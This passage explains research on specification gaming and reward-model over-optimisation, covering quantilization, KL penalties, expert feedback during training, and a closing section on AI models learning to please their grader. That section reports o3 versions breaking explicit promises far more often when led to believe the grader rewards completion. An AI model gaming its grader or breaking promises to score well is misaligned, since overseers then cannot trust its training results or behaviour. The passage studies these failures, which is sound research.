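*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared filtering human recordings by score with optimising the score, on three tasks where the score was misleading. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. Reinforcement learning produced a robot that leaned over and fell. Policies cloned from the highest-scoring recordings did better than reinforcement learning in all three tasks. Compared with cloning all the recordings, though,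 filtering clearly helped only the hopping robot, and only when Carey kept the top 1%. Filtering made the policies somewhat worse in the other two tasks.

### Why optimising has no such limit

A policy trained by reinforcement learning isn't limited to existing recordings. It can spend all its time on behaviour that occurs in one recording in a million, or in none, so neither the increase in frequency nor the divergence has a limit unless the designer imposes one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that without a penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. For best-of-N selection, it grows only with the logarithm of N.

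The usual result is over-optimisation, where the critic's score keeps rising while true quality rises at first and then falls. The policies that exploited T-REX's rewards in Pong and Q*bert are related cases. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an early example, in which an agent trained from scratch on a fixed, learned reward for an Atari game earned increasing reward as its game score collapsed.

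Laidlaw and colleagues studied five settings in which a proxy reward correlates with the true one under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, high average speed normally goes with short journey times. Cars trained with reinforcement learning raised the average speed by blocking the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely but stopped the cars queuing behind them from ever getting on. In all five settings, optimising the proxy without restraint led to a lower true reward than ordinary behaviour.

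*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), by Fluri, Lang and colleagues, explains why a reward model can do well in testing and still lead to a poor policy. They prove that a sufficiently small average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with high regret. If a reward is wrong by 1 in a state that makes up 0.1% of the recorded steps, this adds only 0.001 to its average error, but a policy that stays in that state is misjudged by 1 at every step. This helps explain why the accurate rewards in the experiments by Tien and colleagues led to poor policies.

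An imperfect critic doesn't always lead to this outcome. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a critic that overrates every output by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so picking the highest-scoring output does no harm. The problem arises when the critic overrates the particular kind of behaviour that optimisation makes more common.

Designers can impose a limit by penalising the policy for diverging from a base policy. Language model training usually penalises the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action. Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems can remain under such penalties. Kwa and colleagues explain one way this can happen. If the critic's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get a high average score by exploiting an enormous error very rarely, which barely increases the divergence. The open-source reward models they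 examined seemed to have light tails, so this may not be a pressing problem for those models.

Small changes in action can also add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, Laidlaw and colleagues found that giving slightly less insulin at each step eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. With a penalty on divergence in actions, the policy's true reward was −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6. When the penalty also covered divergence in the situations the policy reached, the true reward rose to −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. However, these figures are for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer with only a learned critic couldn't measure true reward directly.

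### Going back to the expert

Another way to limit over-optimisation is to keep asking for judgements while the policy trains, as Christiano and colleagues did. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how few expert judgements this takes on two tasks that are hard to grade automatically. Qwen3-8B, a small model, wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. A larger Claude model served as the expert and gave each text a written critique and a score. The critic was a copy of the model learning the task.

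In one version, the critic's prompt contains guidance based on the expert's critiques. After every 50 training steps, the expert grades 100 new texts. If the scores have fallen significantly, training stops, the expert gives new feedback, and the critic gets a new prompt. In the other version, the critic trains on the expert's critiques and is updated at fixed intervals, whether or not over-optimisation has begun.

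Ye and Benton measured success as the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved, where 100% is the result of having the expert grade everything:

| Method | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Critic without expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Critic with updated prompts | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Critic trained on critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

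For stories, the trained critic also reached 100%, with a third as many grades. The updated prompts didn't help with the research plans, and for stories nearly all of the gain came before the second update. Written critiques mattered a great deal, because a critic trained only on the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update.

"Few" is relative here, because even the method that used the fewest expert grades needed thousands, and the prompt version used many of its grades to check for over-optimisation. The expert was a language model, whose standard was probably more uniform than that of a group of people. The percentages measure how well the policy satisfied that expert, so they don't show whether the stories were good by anyone else's standard. Repeated feedback also doesn't fully prevent over-optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026),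 a survey, describes work by Wolf and others in which retraining the critic on new human feedback slowed over-optimisation but brought smaller gains each time.

### Learning to please the grader

A capable policy may also learn to infer what its grader rewards and pursue that directly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on made-up documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while company leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise.

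The early version broke its promise in 40% of trials when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and in 24% when they described one that rewards honesty. The late version did so in 87% and 9% of trials, respectively. Later versions also matched the grader's preferences on coding style more often on average, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

The study concerns automated graders in general, not critics trained on ranked demonstrations, and a small robot policy has no beliefs about its grader. But the result suggests a problem with using a critic to train a more capable system. If the system behaves well because it expects the critic to reward good behaviour, high training scores don't show what it would do if it expected the critic to reward something else. Cloning from filtered recordings carries less of this risk, because the policy never receives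 the critic's scores and its training doesn't directly favour guessing them.
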